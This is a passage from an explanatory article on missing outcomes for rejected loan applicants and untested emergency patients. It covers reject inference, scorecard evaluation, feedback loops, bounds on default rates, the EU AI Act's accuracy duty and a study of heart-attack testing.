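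The researchers first asked how well a lender could predict a scorecard's performance without the random sample. Their method, Bayesian evaluation, adds the rejected applicants back into the test. It takes each person's estimated risk from an existing scorecard and draws a label at random with that probability, so someone with a 70% risk counts as a default in about seven of every ten draws. It measures the new scorecard's performance on everyone after each draw and averages the results over many draws.

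The table shows how far each kind of test's estimate typically was from the scorecard's true performance on the random sample. The last column covers the safest 20–40% of applicants.

| Test | Error in AUROC | Error in share of bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers only | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
| Past borrowers, reweighted | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

Bayesian evaluation removed about nine-tenths of the error in AUROC, which is impressive for a method that uses no new repayment data.

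The method may not work as well for other lenders. It assumes that the old scorecard is roughly right about rejected applicants, so a new scorecard that repeats the old one's mistake about some group will pass the test. Monedo's approvals were also fully automatic, so private information probably mattered little there. In the researchers' simulations, the method removed only about half of the error in the share of bad loans, and it became less accurate when they added overrides. It still did much better than testing on past borrowers, so a lender with no random sample has good reason to use it.

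### Better training helps less

The second experiment compared ways of training the scorecard. This time the researchers measured every result on the random sample.

| Training method | AUROC | Bad loans among the safest 20–40% |
|---|---|---|
| Label all rejected applicants as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Heckman-type model (bivariate probit) | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Approved applicants only | 0.798 | 23.9% |
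| Extrapolation with a threshold | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman-type model (two-step) | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-labelling | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most of the methods were hardly better than ignoring the rejected applicants, and two made the scorecard much worse. Labelling every rejected applicant as bad gave the worst results, even though most of them probably would have had bad loans. This method uses past rejections as training labels, so the new model partly copies the old one.

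The researchers' own method works best. It first sets aside the rejected applicants who least resemble past borrowers, because labels for them would be unreliable, and can also drop those who resemble borrowers so closely that they add little. A simple logistic regression then labels only the applicants with the most extreme scores, adding more bad loans than good ones. The method trains boosted trees on the enlarged data and stops when Bayesian evaluation shows no further improvement. Ordinary self-labelling, without these precautions, left the share of bad loans at 23.9%.

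Even the best method lowered the share of bad loans among the safest 30% of the random sample by only 1.8 points. That group is about 590 people, so the margin of error for its share of bad loans is roughly 3 points. Comparing two scorecards on the same people is more precise, but a gain of this size at one lender may not carry over to another.

The published version, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2025), estimates that better training raises the return on each dollar lent by up to 2.07 percentage points, while better evaluation raises it by up to 5.76. Better evaluation pays because it changes how many people the lender approves. The researchers assumed an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest. If the lender recovers half of what a defaulter owes and a share p of borrowers default, the profit per dollar is

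1.1733 · (1 − 0.5p) − 1

This is zero when p is 29.5%. A lender that tests its scorecard only on past borrowers will underestimate p, and may keep lending well past the point where extra loans start to lose money, however good the scorecard is.

These profits are simulated using loan terms from US statistics and don't come from Monedo's accounts. The 2024 preprint also gives gains of $2.97 per loan for training and $29.27 for evaluation. The second figure is hard to accept because it equals 7.8 cents per dollar lent, which is more than the preprint's own maximum of 5.67 cents. The published figures suggest a smaller difference, but the gain for evaluation is still much larger than for training.

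### An older test in Britain

Banasik and Crook reached a similar conclusion with data on 12,208 British applicants. The lender occasionally accepted almost everyone to see how they would repay, and it recorded whom it would normally have rejected. It normally accepted about two-thirds of applicants, and it sent nearly 30% of their accounts to debt recovery within a year.

Reject inference was unnecessary at this lender because models trained only on people it would normally accept predicted all applicants' repayment as well as models trained on everyone. Many of the accepted applicants' loans went bad, so the data already contained plenty of risky borrowers.

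The researchers therefore simulated stricter lenders by building an acceptance score from the 2,540 Scottish applicants and using it to rank the 9,668 from England and Wales. The strictest of these lenders approved only the top fifth of the ranking.

A model trained on that top fifth correctly predicted whether 89.3% of similar people would repay. About 89% of them did repay, so predicting that everyone would repay would have done nearly as well. Among all applicants, the same model was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 66.6% for predicting that everyone would repay and 73.7% for a model trained on all applicants.

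Missing outcomes therefore lowered the strict lender's accuracy by 3.5 points. The lender could have recovered 2.4 of those points by choosing a better cut-off, which requires knowing what share of all applicants default but not which ones. In both studies, much of the benefit comes from knowing a single number, which a small random sample can provide.

Reweighting made the strict lender's model worse, lowering its AUROC from 0.782 to 0.736. Only 167 of the lender's approved applicants resembled the people it rejected, and reweighting used them to represent 5,157 people. Of those 167, 10% were bad borrowers, compared with 39% of the people they represented. Giving them more weight fitted the model mostly to unusually good examples of risky-looking applicants.

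A Heckman-type model made almost no difference. It showed no clear correlation between the unrecorded influences on approval and those on repayment, as one would expect when a formula has replaced the loan officer. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, a Heckman-type model beat self-labelling only when staff overrode more than about 20% of the scorecard's decisions. With few or no overrides it did very badly, so a lender that doesn't know how its old decisions were made takes a real risk by using one.

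### Why a German bank's records can't settle the matter

In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) tested whether more sophisticated statistics could make up for the missing repayment data on rejected applicants. He revisited a 2013 study he had co-written about a German bank. The bank had received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default.

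The 2013 study corrected for private information with a shadow variable, a fact about applicants that helps predict default but did not itself affect the bank's decision. Suppose homeowners default less often and the bank ignored home ownership. If the rejected applicants still include fewer homeowners than their other features would suggest, the bank must have detected their risk in some other way. The size of the shortfall indicates how much riskier they are.

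The original researchers chose the number of months at the current address because it seemed to have no effect on approval, but it also had almost no connection with default. The test statistic for that connection was 0.33, and researchers usually want at least 10.

The resulting estimate was that, among people with the same recorded features, the odds of approval were 939 times as high for someone who would repay as for someone who wouldn't. Bücker reproduced this number and found that the data were compatible with anything from 1.6 to about 630,000. Even this range may be too narrow, because he hasn't shown that his method reaches its nominal 95% coverage.

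None of the bank's other 12 features would have worked as a shadow variable. Only the credit bureau score predicted default well enough, and the bank had also used it to make its decisions. The same difficulty arose in the much larger records of LendingClub, a US lender. A lender trying to avoid defaults will use any fact that predicts them, so its records are unlikely to contain a good shadow variable.

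Reweighting works no better here. The bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, so about 250 new borrowers must represent 3,872 new applicants. One borrower would count 307 times. After weighting, the 4,000 loans contain about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones.

Bücker also tried a milder assumption, that someone who would repay was at most 1.65 times as likely to be approved as someone with the same features who wouldn't. In his analysis of existing customers, nine effects were statistically significant among approved borrowers. Only the higher risk of people in the worst credit bureau class kept a clear direction under this assumption. Much of what a scorecard seems to show about applicants in general may therefore hold only for approved borrowers.

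### How retraining preserves mistakes

New loans will not provide the missing repayment data on rejected applicants if the lender uses the current scorecard to choose every borrower. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an estimated risk of default below 20%. People who recently changed jobs have a true risk of 10%, but by bad luck 6 of the first 20 such borrowers default. The lender updates the scorecard, which raises their estimated risk to 30%, and stops approving them. The lender then gets no new repayment data on this group, so the estimate stays at 30%.

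The opposite mistake, underestimating risk, tends to correct itself. If the true risk is 30% and the first borrowers happen to repay, the lender keeps approving similar people and soon sees the defaults. Retraining therefore corrects underestimates of risk more easily than overestimates. The borrowers who are still approved repay well, so the scorecard seems to be working. In the toy example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, the model keeps rejecting 90% of applicants even though they would repay.

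Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, simulated this process with three sets of real loan records from Taiwan, China and the United States. They trained a model on a random sample of customers, then drew new applicants, added only those the model expected to repay to the training data, and trained it again. Over repeated rounds, accuracy fell slightly, but precision (the share of approved people who repay) and recall (the share of applicants who would repay that the model approves) both rose. Someone watching only precision and recall would think the model was improving.

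According to Bücker, later work by Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that using reject inference in a retraining cycle can raise accuracy while recall falls sharply. The 2025 simulations showed the opposite pattern, so a lender can't rely on any one of these measures as a warning.

Fairness checks can fail for the same reason. A lender may want to know whether creditworthy people from two groups are equally likely to get a loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that if the lender looks only at borrowers, the difference in approval rates is always zero. Every borrower got a loan, so the approval rate is 100% in both groups.

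### What random approvals cost

Random approvals break the loop by showing the lender whether people its scorecard would reject repay their loans, but they can be expensive. If 66% of these loans went bad and the lender recovered half of each defaulted debt, it would lose about $80 on each $375 loan under the loan terms that Kozodoi and colleagues assumed. A sample of Monedo's size would cost roughly $158,000. If better evaluation brought in the full 5.76 cents per dollar lent, the lender would earn that back after about 7,300 ordinary loans. It would take longer if the benefit were smaller, and the lender would need new samples as the economy and the mix of applicants changed.

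A smaller sample is often enough to help a lender choose its cut-off and notice if its tests were far too optimistic. On the same assumptions, about 500 random loans would cost $40,000 and let the lender estimate the overall share of bad loans to within about 4 percentage points. That sample would be a poor basis for training a scorecard with thousands of features.

Scarone and Baeza-Yates found that approving 2–5% of rejected applicants was enough to show how serious the feedback loop was, at almost no cost. They also found that accuracy was highest when the lender approved none of them, while the quality of the model's rejections improved when it approved some. The cost may not be low for every lender. Approving rejected applicants should cost little when most of them would repay, but at Monedo most of them probably would not have.

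The experiment can also harm borrowers. About 1,300 people in Monedo's random sample fell at least three months behind, and the lender would normally have refused many of them. People who can't repay a loan may face collection calls and a worse credit record. But creditworthy people whom the scorecard wrongly rejects benefit from the experiment, and would keep benefiting if the lender corrected the mistake.

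*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes limiting how far below the cut-off a lender approves applicants, and how often. This avoids the worst losses, but the lender learns nothing about people below the lower limit. The lender could instead give every applicant some chance of approval, smaller for riskier people, and record that chance. An approved applicant who had a 1% chance would then count 100 times in the analysis. These weights would be correct, unlike those that analysts estimate from old decisions, but the results for the riskiest people would depend on very few loans.

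### Car loans assigned to a person or a formula

Lenders can also randomly assign applications to human or automated underwriting. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a US car lender that did this for years. They found that automated underwriting led to 6.8% fewer defaults and 10.2% higher profits than human underwriting.

The lender buys loans that car dealers arrange for customers with poor credit. An underwriter reviews each application, decides whether to make an offer and sets the interest rate, and the dealer then chooses among offers from several lenders. From the end of 2012, a random draw sent each application either to a human underwriter or to an automated system, with equal chances at first. *Human vs. Machine* (2020), an early draft marked as preliminary, describes about 140,000 resulting loans. Roughly 23.5% of the loans from human underwriters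 defaulted, and the rate for automated loans was 1.6 percentage points lower.

The lender has no outcomes for applications it rejected or for offers that dealers turned down, so the experiment can't show how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid. But because a random draw divided the applications, the two sets of loans show what each process produces from similar applicants. The automated system also made about as many loans as the human underwriters did, so it didn't achieve fewer defaults just by lending less. The same condition made the comparisons of bail judges with algorithms in New York fairer than the one in Dane County.

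The automated system was fairly simple. According to the supplement by Jansen and colleagues, it used a regression equation to estimate each applicant's risk of default. Human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted applicants into risk tiers. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, and most of the difference came from risky and complicated ones. Many people in the industry had expected the reverse, because a human can consider unusual circumstances that a formula ignores.

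Part of the gap may reflect the underwriters' incentives rather than the quality of their predictions. They earned commission and competed with other lenders for each loan, and the draft reports that they charged interest rates 0.44 percentage points lower than the automated system did. For high-risk borrowers, the lender also restricted loans above 125% of the car's value, and human-approved loans clustered at that limit. Loans just below it were much more likely to default if a human had approved them. An underwriter who knows a loan is risky but wants the commission would produce this pattern, and better predictions wouldn't change it.

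The advantage of automated underwriting may also depend on stable conditions. Khoei compared loans on either side of the credit scores at which lenders switched between human and automated underwriting. Automated underwriting did better before the COVID-19 pandemic, but human underwriters did better after it began. A formula fitted to earlier borrowers may have adjusted slowly, while people could take account of job losses and new government support as they occurred.

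## An Australian lender and the range of answers its data allow

A lender that has made no random loans can still report the range in which its default rate would have fallen if it had lent to everyone. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, gives the figures for applications to LendingClub in 2012. LendingClub rejected 337,277 applications and made 53,367 loans with a known result, of which 8,644 (16%) ended in default. If it had lent to everyone and every rejected applicant had repaid, the default rate would have been 8,644 / 390,644, or 2%. If every rejected applicant had defaulted, the rate would have been 345,921 / 390,644, or 89%.

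The range from 2% to 89% comes from the same worst-case reasoning that gave a range for the bail algorithm's failure rate. Its width has little to do with sample size. With so many loans, the margin of error on the 16% is only about 0.3 percentage points, and ten times as many records from the same lender would barely change the range.

The range narrows if the analyst assumes that rejected applicants would have defaulted at least as often as accepted ones, but at most twice as often. Applied to all applicants as one group, this assumption gives a default rate between 16% and 30%. But LendingClub required a credit score of at least 660, and 204,000 of the applicants had a lower score or none on file. None of them got a loan, so there are no similar borrowers whose default rate the analyst could double. If the analyst makes the assumption only for applicants who met the minimum score, and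 allows any default rate for the rest, the range is 8% to 65%.

### Limiting how much riskier rejected applicants can be

Rambachan and colleagues turn this kind of assumption into a general method. The analyst compares rejected and accepted applicants who have the same recorded features, and states the lowest and highest ratio between their default rates. Let p(x) be the default rate among accepted applicants with features x, and a(x) the share of such applicants whom the lender accepted. If the ratio lies between L and Γ, then

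p(x) · [a(x) + (1 − a(x)) · L] ≤ P(default | x) ≤ p(x) · [a(x) + (1 − a(x)) · Γ]

Setting both L and Γ to 1 amounts to assuming selection on observables. Letting the rejected applicants' default rate be anything from 0% to 100% gives the worst-case range. The range is narrow for types of applicant whom the lender usually accepted, because few of their outcomes are missing.

Suppose a lender has two types of applicant and is testing a new scorecard that would accept the first type and reject the second. The analyst assumes a ratio between 1 and 2.

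| | New scorecard accepts | New scorecard rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Received a loan in the past | 300 | 100 |
| Defaults among those loans | 30 (10%) | 30 (30%) |
| Possible defaults among the others | 20 to 40 | 120 to 240 |
| Default rate if everyone had a loan | 10% to 14% | 30% to 54% |

An important measure of the scorecard is the share of would-be defaulters it rejects. Among past borrowers it is 30 out of 60, or 50%. Among all applicants, the lowest possible share is 150 / (150 + 70), or 68%, which occurs if the ratio is 1 for the second type and 2 for the first. The highest is 270 / (270 + 50), or 84%, which occurs if those ratios are swapped. The ratio can differ between the two types, so an analyst who tried only 1 for both and then 2 for both would get 75% and 79%, a much narrower range than the data allow.

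In the same figures, the second type is riskier than the first at any ratio between 1 and 2. The two would be equally risky only if rejected applicants of the first type defaulted six times as often as accepted ones, while rejected applicants of the second type were no riskier than accepted ones. Six is therefore the breakdown point, the smallest value of Γ at which the conclusion that the second type is riskier could fail. An analyst can report it to show how firm the conclusion is, without deciding what the true ratio is.

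Other data can set the limits instead. A bank may know whether rejected applicants defaulted on a credit card, and may be willing to assume that card and loan outcomes match as often for them as for borrowers. Suppose the outcomes match for 90% of borrowers, and 6% of rejected applicants defaulted on a card. Card and loan outcomes would then differ for 10% of rejected applicants. Their loan default rate could be as high as 16%, if the 6% defaulted on the loan too, along with another 10% who had paid their card. It could be as low as 4%, if the 6% all repaid the loan and another 4% who had paid their card defaulted. Where cases are assigned to decision-makers at random, differences between strict and lenient decision-makers can also set limits, as they did in Rambachan's test of New York judges.

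### Personal loans at Commonwealth Bank

Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The bank offered up to 50,000 Australian dollars, and half of the applications were for 10,000 or less. About a third of all applications ended in a loan, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months.

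An application could fail to become a loan because the bank rejected it or because the applicant turned down the offer, so private information could have influenced either side's choice. For example, an applicant might have had a better offer from another bank, which Commonwealth Bank's records wouldn't show.

The researchers trained a credit score on funded loans and assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as funded ones with the same features. They then raised the upper limit, Γ, which widened the ranges. With Γ at 1, the score's AUROC was 0.637. With Γ at 1.5, it could be anywhere from 0.575, which is barely useful, to 0.705, which is about as good as the New York bail model.

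They also compared applicants with incomes above and below the median.

| | Lower income | Higher income | Does the difference survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, Γ = 1 | 0.169 | 0.136 | Until Γ reaches 1.69 |
| AUROC, Γ = 1 | 0.616 | 0.603 | No, gone by Γ = 1.25 |

The score's squared error was 24% larger for lower-income applicants, and this conclusion is fairly robust. It could be wrong only if some unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones who look the same on paper. The small difference in AUROC is not robust. With Γ at 1.25, AUROC could be anywhere from 0.581 to 0.654 for the lower-income group and from 0.567 to 0.653 for the higher-income group.

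The ranges overlap at that point, so the data can't establish a difference in AUROC between the two groups. But the groups could still be almost 0.09 apart, so the researchers overstate the result when they write that any disparity is "ruled out".

The two measures may disagree because squared error tends to rise with the default rate when defaults are uncommon, while AUROC depends only on ranking. If lower-income applicants default more often, the score could have a larger squared error for them but rank them just as well. The errors are also puzzlingly large. If 2% of loans default, a score that gave everyone zero risk would have a squared error of only 0.02. Either this score greatly overstates risk or the test data contained many more defaults than that.

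The lower limit is also questionable. People who turned down an offer because another bank charged less may be safer than those who accepted it. Allowing for that would widen every range, so the difference in squared error might stop holding before 1.69.

Rambachan and colleagues also built a cautious score that uses the upper bound on each applicant's risk. If the bank funded only the safest third of applicants, switching to this score with Γ at 2 would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications. If two applicants each have an estimated risk of 5%, but the bank funded 90% of people like the first and 10% of people like the second, their upper bounds are 5.5% and 9.5%. The cautious score therefore penalizes the kinds of people the bank has seldom lent to, and a bank that relied on it would keep learning little about them.

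### A better rule, whatever the missing outcomes are

Sometimes an analyst can compare two rules without knowing the missing outcomes. Liu and colleagues ask whether another rule would make fewer errors than the one already in use in each of two groups, without widening the gap between the groups' approval rates. They prove that it is enough to check the case most favorable to the existing rule, in which the analyst fills in every missing outcome as if that rule had been right. If the other rule still does better, it would do better whatever the missing outcomes were.

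Suppose a scorecard rejects a certain type of applicant, and 100 people of this type apply from each of two equally large groups. Under an earlier policy, the lender made loans to 80 of the 100 in each group, of whom 65 repaid and 15 defaulted. Nobody knows whether the other 20 would have repaid. Rejecting all 100 is a mistake for the 65 who repaid and correct for at most 35, the 15 who defaulted and the 20 who got no loan. Approving all 100 would therefore reduce errors by at least 30 in each group. It would also add 100 approvals in each group, so the gap in approval rates would stay the same.

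Calculating a separate range for each rule could hide this result. Suppose both rules also reject another 200 people in each group whose outcomes are unknown. The scorecard then makes between 65 and 285 errors per group, and the alternative makes between 15 and 235. The ranges overlap heavily, but the alternative always makes at least 30 fewer errors, because the 200 people add the same number of errors to both rules.

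The proof is strong, but its conditions are hard to meet. In each group, the recorded outcomes must show that the existing rule was wrong in more than half of the cases where the two rules disagree. A lender that has followed its scorecard strictly has no repayment records for the people the scorecard rejects, so it can't prove that approving them would be better. The method also needs observed outcomes of both kinds for every type of applicant, which rules out data like LendingClub's.

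It also counts a default and a needless rejection as equally bad, although a default usually costs a lender much more. In the example, if a default cost three times as much as rejecting someone who would have repaid, approving everyone could cost the lender up to 3 × 35 = 105, compared with 65 for rejecting everyone. Equal approval rates are also only one idea of fairness. Liu and colleagues are still developing a statistical test for real samples and haven't yet published an application to real data.

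If no rule passes the test, the existing rule may still be poor, because the result means only that some pattern of missing outcomes would justify keeping it.

### What accuracy means under the EU AI Act

Missing outcomes also affect what a company can truthfully report to a regulator. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, and their instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, according to the Commission's *Recital 74* page.

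These duties don't apply yet. The *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as credit scoring. The date for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

Article 15 sets no minimum score and no method for handling missing outcomes. A developer could calculate an AUROC from past borrowers and declare it as the system's accuracy, although the system will assess everyone who applies. Liu and colleagues warn that such figures may misrepresent performance and leave out the cases that matter most to a regulator. The developer could make the declaration more useful by stating whose outcomes were available, what it assumed about everyone else, and how much the figure could change if that assumption were wrong. The Act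 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, so official guidance could still call for these details.

Liu and colleagues' proof could be useful in discrimination cases. Under US employment law, a hiring procedure that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful, even if it is job-related, when a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. An employer might argue that nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have performed. The proof would rebut that argument wherever its conditions hold, though a court might not accept its measures of accuracy and fairness.

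### Whether a range can guide a decision

A decision rule can use a range of risks directly, though it is reasonable to doubt that "between 2% and 89%" helps a bank that has to accept or reject each applicant. Suppose a default costs the bank 4 units and rejecting someone who would have repaid costs 1. For an applicant whose risk is between 10% and 14%, accepting costs at most 4 × 0.14 = 0.56 on average, while rejecting costs at most 1 × 0.90 = 0.90. A bank that wants to minimize its worst-case cost should accept. If the range is 15% to 25%, accepting costs at most 1.00 and rejecting at most 0.85, so the bank should reject. Rambachan and colleagues prove that the best rule of this kind always compares a weighted average of the two bounds with a cut-off.

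This rule is cautious by design, so it can lead the bank to reject good applicants. With a single estimate of 15%, the bank would have accepted the second applicant, perhaps rightly.

To measure the drawback, Mansouri took the 53,367 LendingClub loans, whose outcomes were known, and hid more than half of the outcomes. He hid defaults more often, so that among loans with the same features, the odds of default were three times as high for hidden loans as for visible ones. He repeated this 20 times, each time comparing three models by their average error on their worst 5% and 10% of predictions.

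| Assumption about hidden loans | Comparisons decided correctly | Decided wrongly | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk as visible loans | 104 | 16 | 0 |
| Odds of default up to 3 times as high or as low | 37 | 0 | 83 |

Someone who had to choose a model every time would have done quite well with the simple assumption, but could not have told which 16 choices were wrong. With the range, they would have known that 37 choices were safe and that the others depended on a guess.

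The narrower answer also depends on an assumption, that Γ equals 1. This is a claim about people whose outcomes nobody has seen, and a lender that reports a single figure makes it whether or not it says so. The lender should therefore state the assumption and defend it. If a range of 2% to 89% is too wide to act on, the lender needs to learn more about its rejected applicants rather than leave the range out of the report.

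The weak point is the choice of Γ. A lender has a reason to pick a small value and its critics a large one, and a range based on too small a value is misleading. In Mansouri's experiment, ranges that assumed a Γ below 2 never contained the true error. He suggests asking experts for default probabilities instead. If 10% of accepted applicants of some type defaulted, and experts think the figure for similar rejected applicants is between 5% and 20%, the implied Γ is 2.25. Approving some applicants at random is better still, because the lender can then measure the difference between the two groups.

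A range can also show which missing outcomes are most worth finding. When Mansouri recovered about 16% of the hidden loan outcomes, choosing those that could change a model's measured error the most, the gap between the bounds typically shrank by 61%, compared with 16% when choosing at random. A lender can't look up how a rejected applicant would have repaid, since the loan never existed. But a hospital may be able to learn from other hospitals' records what happened to patients who went elsewhere for later care.

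## Testing for heart attack in the emergency room

A rejected loan applicant has no loan to default on, but a patient whom doctors send home untested can still have a heart attack. If the patient comes back to the hospital or dies, there is usually a record. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used such records to check doctors' decisions at a top-ranked US hospital, and found that doctors tested many patients who had almost nothing to gain and failed to test others at high risk. The evidence of overtesting is strong and the evidence of undertesting is fairly convincing, but it is much less certain how many lives more testing would save.

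A heart attack here means a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. Its symptoms, such as nausea or shortness of breath, can also come from acid reflux or a virus. Doctors have two cheap screening tools: the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Neither can confirm a blockage. To confirm one, a cardiologist has to perform a catheterization, passing an instrument into the arteries, injecting dye and taking x-rays. The procedure costs about $28,000 and causes a stroke in roughly 0.4% of patients. Doctors can first order a stress test, which monitors the heart during exercise and costs about $4,000, but a patient with a positive result still needs a catheterization. If there is a blockage, the cardiologist usually opens it with a small metal tube called a stent.

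The study covers 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients between January 2010 and May 2015. It leaves out people aged 80 or over, those with serious illnesses such as dementia, and those with a recent heart attack. A patient counts as tested if they had a stress test or catheterization within ten days of the visit, which happened after 2.9% of visits. Of those tests, 14.6% led to a stent or bypass surgery. The outcome label is whether a test led to treatment, so only the 2.9% of visits followed by a test have one.

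The researchers built a model to predict this outcome. It combines boosted trees with a lasso regression, a linear model that drops the less useful variables. Its inputs were 16,405 facts available when the patient reached the triage desk, such as age, main symptom, and two years of diagnoses and laboratory results. The researchers trained the model on three-quarters of the patients and tested it on the rest.

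### Tests that found little

Mullainathan and Obermeyer sorted tested patients into fifths by predicted risk. The last column applies the same cut-offs to all visits, whether or not doctors ordered a test.

| Predicted risk | Tests that led to treatment | Cost per life-year saved | Share of visits tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
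| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |
| All | 14.6% | $89,714 | 2.9% |

Health economists often treat $150,000 as the most a procedure should cost per life-year gained. The average test was well below that, but 62% of the tests were above it.

An average can hide tests that are poor value. Suppose a test costs $10,000, treating a blockage costs $15,000, and each treatment adds one year of life. In a group of 100 patients where one has a blockage, testing and treatment cost $1,015,000 and add one life-year. In a group of 100 where 40 have a blockage, they cost $1.6 million and add 40 life-years, or $40,000 per life-year. The average across both groups is about $64,000 per life-year, which looks like good value even though half of the tests were done in a group where a life-year cost about $1 million.

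Doctors' private information can't explain the overtesting, because the test result shows whether the patient had a blockage that needed treatment, whatever made the doctor order the test. The researchers didn't have to guess any outcomes because these patients had all been tested. Similarly, a lender can check whether a model was right to reject a loan that a loan officer approved, because the lender knows whether the borrower repaid it.

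The cost figures depend on assumptions. Mullainathan and Obermeyer assumed, based on clinical trials, that timely treatment reduces the harm from a blockage by 25%. But even if the reduction is 30%, tests in the third group cost $157,552 per life-year. Cardiologists may also have placed some stents that patients didn't need, in which case the tests were worth even less than they seem. A more serious limitation is that the calculation counts only the benefits of treatment. It omits the value of ruling out a blockage, which may reassure a patient or prompt the doctor to look for another cause.

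Part of the waste comes from the choice of test. According to Mullainathan and Obermeyer's *Appendix to: Diagnosing Physician Error* (2021), stress tests were poor value in every risk group, costing at least $465,476 per life-year. Catheterization was good value in the top three fifths of patients by risk. A hospital could therefore save money by ordering fewer stress tests, even without a model to choose patients.

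### Why the researchers didn't fill in the missing results

Doctors tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest-risk group. An analyst who trusted the model could use its predictions to estimate how many blockages doctors missed among the untested patients. In the data set aside for evaluation, doctors' tests found 266 patients who needed treatment, and the model's predictions implied another 2,738 among untested high-risk patients. If those predictions were correct, doctors missed about nine in ten blockages. Earlier research, from before testing became widespread, put the figure between 2% and 11%.

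With bail and loans, private information can make a model underestimate the risk of people who were turned down. Here it makes a model overestimate the risk of untested patients, because doctors test the patients who worry them most. Suppose they test ten of 100 patients with identical records because of an alarming ECG, and find four blockages. A model without the ECG data will predict 36 blockages among the other 90, even if only one of them has a blockage.

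Doctors ordered an ECG at 29.4% of visits. Mullainathan and Obermeyer left ECGs out of the main model because most patients didn't have one, but used them to look for private information, meaning facts that doctors had and the model lacked. Among patients with the same predicted risk, doctors were 7.2 percentage points more likely to test those whose ECG showed a warning sign called ST elevation, and those tests were 24.7 points more likely to lead to treatment. Doctors were therefore using valuable private information.

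The researchers then trained a second model that also used the ECG trace. Predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, and for all of the highest-risk untested patients. The researchers took this as a sign that the first model had greatly overestimated risk among the untested.

The ECG may not account for the whole fall. The researchers also trained the second model on later heart problems among untested patients, and its inputs included whether doctors had tested the patient, so it could give untested patients lower scores even if the ECG added nothing. The results for ST elevation are clearer evidence of private information. Either way, the researchers had good reason not to impute the missing test results, and an ECG is only one of the things a doctor can see.

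### Harm in the next thirty days

The researchers looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days instead of guessing what a test would have found. They counted an adverse event if a patient died, had a dangerous heart rhythm or cardiac arrest, or received a delayed diagnosis of heart damage that a troponin test confirmed. If doctors had skipped the test because they could see that a patient was safe, such events should have been rare.

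For untested patients, the study's framework can be written as

P(event) = μ + ζ · P(blockage)

where μ is the chance of an event from other causes and ζ is the extra chance that an untreated blockage adds. Neither is known, so the researchers couldn't convert events into a number of missed blockages. They used a threshold from emergency medicine instead. Widely used decision rules, such as the HEART score, imply that doctors should consider testing a group of patients if more than 2% would otherwise have an adverse event within 30 days. This figure includes events from other causes. Mullainathan and Obermeyer don't claim that 2% is the ideal threshold, only that doctors accept it and wouldn't knowingly leave patients above it untested.

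The event rate among all eligible untested patients was 1.1%, too low to justify testing everyone. But it was 15.6% in the riskiest of ten groups and 6.8% in the next. The researchers set the group boundaries using tested patients, who are generally at higher risk, so few untested patients fell into the top groups. The riskiest group contained only 0.15% of them, with roughly 90 visits and 14 events. The top four groups, with 6.9% of untested patients, all had rates clearly above 2%.

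These events could have other causes. The equation uses the same μ for everyone, but people at high risk of a blockage tend to have other illnesses too, and some would have died within a month anyway. If μ were 5% in a very sick group, the group's event rate would exceed the threshold even if doctors had missed no blockages. The risk score may make this problem worse. Two of its four component models were trained to predict adverse events among untested patients, so a high score could partly reflect the risk of such events from any cause.

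The best reply is to leave out deaths without a diagnosed heart problem. Even then, 4.9% of untested patients in the riskiest of four groups had either heart damage confirmed by troponin or a dangerous heart rhythm, more than twice the threshold. The researchers also point out that they missed some events. They had national death records, but they could see other events only if patients returned to the same hospital system, and a large unaffiliated hospital was two blocks away.

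Even a confirmed heart attack might have begun after the visit, in which case no test during the visit could have found it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, which found that ECG models can fail on untested patients, also calls 30-day events an imperfect proxy outcome, since many missed blockages cause no event within a month. The event rates are therefore good evidence that many untested patients were at high risk, but they are not a count of missed heart attacks.

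### When doctors choose not to treat

A doctor may recognize a high risk and still decide against testing, for example because the patient is too frail for a stent. The researchers had already excluded untested patients if the doctor diagnosed heart damage or the troponin test was positive, because they assumed the doctor knew about the problem and had a reason not to test further. The high-risk untested patients who remained averaged 58.5 years old, close to the tested patients' average of 57.8. Those with a recorded reason to avoid treatment averaged 68.5. But a doctor might notice frailty that isn't in the records.

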